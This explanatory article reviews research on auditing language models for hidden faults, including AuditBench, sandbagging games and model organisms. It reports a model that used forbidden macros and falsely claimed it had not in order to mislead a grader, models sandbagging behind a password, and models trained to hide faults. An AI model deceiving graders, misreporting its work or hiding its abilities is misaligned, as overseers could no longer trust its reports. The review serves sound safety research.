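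Searching the training data often worked better than reading activations. When agents could search only the text from the first stage of training, many found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the NLA gave no benefit. When they could also search data from later stages, they looked mainly there and did worse, and the NLA helped again. A developer who suspects the training data should therefore search all of it, including the general text used before the model was trained to act as an assistant.

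Two choices in the experiment may have favoured the NLA. It started as a copy of the target, so its weights already held some knowledge of the invented study, although an NLA for a real product would have the same advantage. The researchers also extended an older grading rule to give credit for evidence from inside the model, because the old rule had undervalued it. They checked the new rule against 22 reports they had graded by hand.

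### Why a good tool may not help the investigator

AuditBench tests many more models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. The scoring was generous, since a run counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right.

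| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that has the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| A helper that has the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that chooses the first words of many replies | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

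The tools in the first five rows use only the model's outputs, and the best of them raised the success rate by more than 20 percentage points. The benefit of internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target. If the target had learned its behaviour from documents that described it, and had received the milder of two kinds of training against confession, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. If it had learned from example conversations instead, the same tools made almost no difference. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

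Across the four groups, these gains and losses average out to roughly zero, but that average includes honesty steering, which greatly lowered the success rate. The other four internal tools raised it by about 3 points on average, far less than the best output-only tools did.

Some internal tools worked well in particular cases. One target was sceptical of AI regulation only when it discussed specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with SAEs and 14 with an activation oracle. Two output-only helpers did slightly better, with 15 each. Sheshadri and colleagues note that OpenAI researchers have also used SAEs to expose features linked to problematic behaviour. Over all the AuditBench models, however, SAEs provided little benefit.

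Several tools produced useful evidence when the researchers tested them alone but didn't help the agent. Sometimes the agent didn't use them. In two thirds of the runs where it could make the model continue raw text, it never did. The agent used other tools in place of better methods. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on these false leads.

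The agent also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model cheated at programming problems by writing the expected answers directly into its code. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which were a clue to the cheating, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed it. A more capable agent or an experienced engineer might have done better, so these results depend on both the tools and the fairly small model used as the agent.

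### Models that hide their abilities

In most auditing games every target has a fault, but real investigators also have to recognise healthy models. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could do this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A model sandbags when it does worse on a test than it could, which might lead a developer to release a dangerous model in the belief that it is harmless. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, split into two teams. One team trained five models, two of which sandbagged unless the prompt contained a password, and gave the healthy models distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. The other team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

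The investigators first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes for deception. They classified one model correctly, compared with the three they would have gotten right by calling every model healthy. They missed one sandbagger and labeled all three healthy models as sandbaggers.

The probes gave the right signal on one sandbagger across many tests, which made them more effective than the output-only methods. But the distracting habits also triggered the probes, and the investigators struggled to decide when to trust them. A probe's accuracy on ordinary examples therefore doesn't show how well it will work on a model designed to mislead it.

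In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the investigators could also train the models. Training on a single correct example of a test answer restored both sandbaggers to full performance. It also improved some models that weren't sandbagging, so improvement didn't prove sandbagging. The investigators still classified only two of the five models correctly. The training is still useful to a developer who only wants to know what a model can do, because it removes the sandbagging whether or not anyone has detected it.

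This result comes from one team and one set of five models, and the team's opponents were trying to defeat it. Accidental faults may be easier to find. The researchers tried SAEs and other probes after the game, when they already knew the answers, and found some of them promising.

### When the model's own explanation is enough

An internal tool can seem useful just because investigators without it didn't ask the model the right questions. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed *Pando* to rule this out. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. For example, a model might decide whether to break a safety policy based on the level of oversight, whether anyone is keeping logs, and the estimated risk. Each case listed ten facts, and the rule used one to four of them.

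Some models learned to explain their true rule, some learned to give a convincing false one, and some learned no explanation. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one internal tool, and had to predict what the model would decide in new cases.

Zhong and colleagues also derived a limit on how much a tool can help. Let *D* be the decisions the agent has seen, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new case and *Y* the model's decision in that case. With the best possible use of the evidence:

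0 ≤ accuracy(*D*, *V*, *W*) − accuracy(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

Here *I* measures how much the tool's output reveals about the decision beyond what the agent can already work out. If the model has truthfully explained its rule, the tool adds nothing, so *I* and the gain are both zero.

The experiments supported this. When the explanations were true, asking the model worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were false or missing, gradient-based tools raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Gradients, like the estimates in an attribution graph, measure how strongly the output would respond to a small change. SAEs, circuit tracing and a method that converts intermediate activations into words gave no reliable benefit.

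According to Zhong and colleagues, the less successful tools did worse because they mostly showed which facts the model had read, such as "logging is off". Gradients better showed which facts had affected the decision, which is what an engineer needs to know to find the cause of a fault. Even gradients gave only a modest improvement, in a test the researchers had deliberately made simple. The researchers also ran an automated search for better methods, but its 78 experiments found little more.

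### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

All these success rates come from planted faults, which may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually plant a fault by giving a finished model extra training on one narrow subject. This can leave strong traces of the subject in the activations, even when the model is processing unrelated text.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *The Model Organism Lottery*. A "model organism" is a model with a planted fault. The researchers planted three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. For each quirk, they trained several models by different methods and adjusted the training so that nearly all the models showed the quirk about equally often. They then tried to detect the quirks with activation oracles,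 steering and two methods that turn activations into words.

The results varied widely between models that behaved almost alike. Quirks were often harder to detect when the researchers blended them into part of the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural fault would arise. Detection became harder still when they trained a second model on the first one's replies. No other training method made detection consistently easier or harder across quirks, tools and types of model. A high score on one set of planted faults may therefore reflect how the researchers planted them.

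Success also depends on what the fault is about. *How to train your model organism (2026)* tested three internal tools on models with planted biases in clinical settings. All three helped an agent discover biases about race, but steering lowered the agent's success with biases about age by 0.21 on the study's scale.

Szablewski and colleagues used models with only about a billion weights, so the size of the effect in commercial models is unknown. Their results suggest that the usual tests are too optimistic. The sandbagging game may be too pessimistic, because few natural faults come with decoys.

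### Faults that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested tools for inspecting a model's internal state on natural behaviour. Since they couldn't know the true causes, they tested whether a tool helped an investigator predict the effect of changing the prompt.

They gave models tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had Claude Opus 4.6 pick out unexpected behaviour. Opus then edited each prompt in 10 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour occurred in 30 new replies. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing this function:

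randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

With the values 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 replies because the names "max" and "min" misled it. When Opus renamed them to "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30.

In the main test, a newer model, Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour substantially. In some runs it could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. Opus 4.8 made 1,294 of these predictions for Gemma, half of them about edits that had worked.

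None of the tools helped. The change in AUC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, which is compatible with no effect, regardless of how many consultations or tokens the researchers allowed. They got the same result with a second target and with investigators from OpenAI and Google. *Understanding AI from the Inside (2026)*, a review of the field, also concludes that such tools don't yet clearly help AI investigators, but it bases this on work by Karvonen and others, so it isn't independent confirmation.

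Opus 4.8 did use the tools' output, which corrected some predictions and made others wrong. The output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. The NLA's output described such a link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Zhong and colleagues had found much the same problem with planted rules.

This also helps explain why planted faults are easier to find. If a model has learned to keep a secret word, an investigator can look for an active concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. In the randomNum case, "max" and "min" were already in the prompt, so a description of the activations that mentioned them would not have seemed suspicious.

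The negative result is more credible because three of the four researchers, Ong, Kantamneni and Marks, also helped to develop NLAs. However, the investigator could read activations but not change them, so the test doesn't apply to patching or steering. It also covered only behaviour that an edit to the prompt could switch on or off. For such behaviour, an engineer can edit the prompt instead of reading activations. Prompt editing cost about two dollars per case in this study.

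Editing prompts doesn't reveal where in training a fault came from. NLAs seemed to have an advantage there, since they led Anthropic to the faulty translations behind Opus 4.6's Russian replies. Karvonen and colleagues question how much the NLA contributed. They told two older models about the language switching, without naming the cause, and asked each model ten times for its five best guesses. Opus 4.1 had the right cause among its first three guesses every time, and Opus 4.5 did in six of ten attempts. For the unreported tool result of 492, both models put the right cause first every time.

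The researchers who wrote these descriptions knew the answers, and their choice of details may have helped the models. Asking a model for a list of guesses is an easy way to get hypotheses, though it doesn't establish which one is correct. The results suggest that engineers most need help choosing between hypotheses, and the three tools gave no benefit on that task.

### What developers report about their own models

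When a company releases a model, it often publishes a system card, a long document about the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's cards include findings from inside its models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reproduce an example from the card for Claude Mythos Preview. During training, the model was given a task that forbade macros, a type of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had used none. The NLA's descriptions referred to a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it, though the model had written nothing about a grader or about misleading one.

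The program alone showed that the model had broken the rule and made a false statement about it. The NLA added a possible motive, which is harder to check. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 also use internal tools mainly for questions whose answers can't be checked independently. These include whether a model silently recognised a test, thought about its grader or had negative emotions that it didn't express. Anthropic hedges most of these findings.

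Auditors usually suspect the cause before they start, so the tools tend to provide support for an existing idea. In another case, Opus 4.6 kept giving 48 as the answer to a problem although its own working repeatedly led to 24. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already suspected that the model had memorised a wrong answer in training when they used the NLA to investigate.

Internal access can still reveal a model's hidden awareness that it is being tested, which its outputs don't show. In the blackmail test on Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers found the effect of this awareness by changing the model's activations. The study by Karvonen and colleagues did not allow such changes.

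### Whether single neurons have clear meanings

Interpreting a model would be easier if each neuron had one meaning, but most researchers gave up that hope long ago. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued in an essay that they gave up too soon. Hindustan Times describes his main example, a neuron in an image-recognition model that responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had often cited it as proof that models mix unrelated concepts, but Cammarata believes it detects pointed objects. It also responds to cats' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

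He then studied GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, while working at OpenAI, he could interpret only 1.7% of them. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way, so the larger uncertainty is whether other researchers would agree with his labels.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that engineers may understand some of what a neuron does but be unable to guarantee that they understand all of it. He suggested that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. This objection is hard to answer because neurons can combine in so many ways. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, and a dangerous combination could involve more than two.

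The two claims are compatible. If Cammarata is right, engineers will have better labels for what is active when a model makes a mistake, which could help them form hypotheses. They would still need to intervene on the model to find out which neurons caused the mistake. Nanda's objection matters more to someone who wants to prove that a model has no dangerous faults, because that requires knowing about every combination. It is also unclear whether Cammarata's method will work on the much larger models that companies sell today.

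### What outsiders can inspect

The developer of a closed model can read its activations, but customers and most independent researchers see only what it writes. Anyone with enough computing power can use all the methods described here on an open model.

Outsiders can still learn a lot from outputs. Stella Laurenzo used only session files to document the decline of Claude Code in 2026, and anyone who can send a model many prompts can run experiments like those by Karvonen and colleagues. But the best output-only tools in AuditBench require more than chat access, because they make the model continue raw text, write the user's side of a conversation or start its reply with chosen words. An investigator limited to chat is in the position of the agent that succeeded in 35.5% of runs rather than the one that reached 58.0%.

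Developers could therefore help outside evaluators considerably by letting them control the format of the prompt and the start of the reply, without giving them the weights or activations. Developers should probably also let evaluators train the model on a few examples, since this was the investigators' most effective method in the sandbagging game. A developer could run the training on its own servers and return only the trained model's replies.

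A developer's claims about a model's internal state are much harder to check from outside. Outsiders can't rerun the NLA on a closed model, and sometimes can't even reproduce the behaviour the NLA is supposed to explain. In one experiment, a hidden reward led Opus 4.6 to give even numbers when the user had asked for odd ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that this result depended on small details of the prompt and the sampling settings. The behaviour did not seem to occur at all through the public API.
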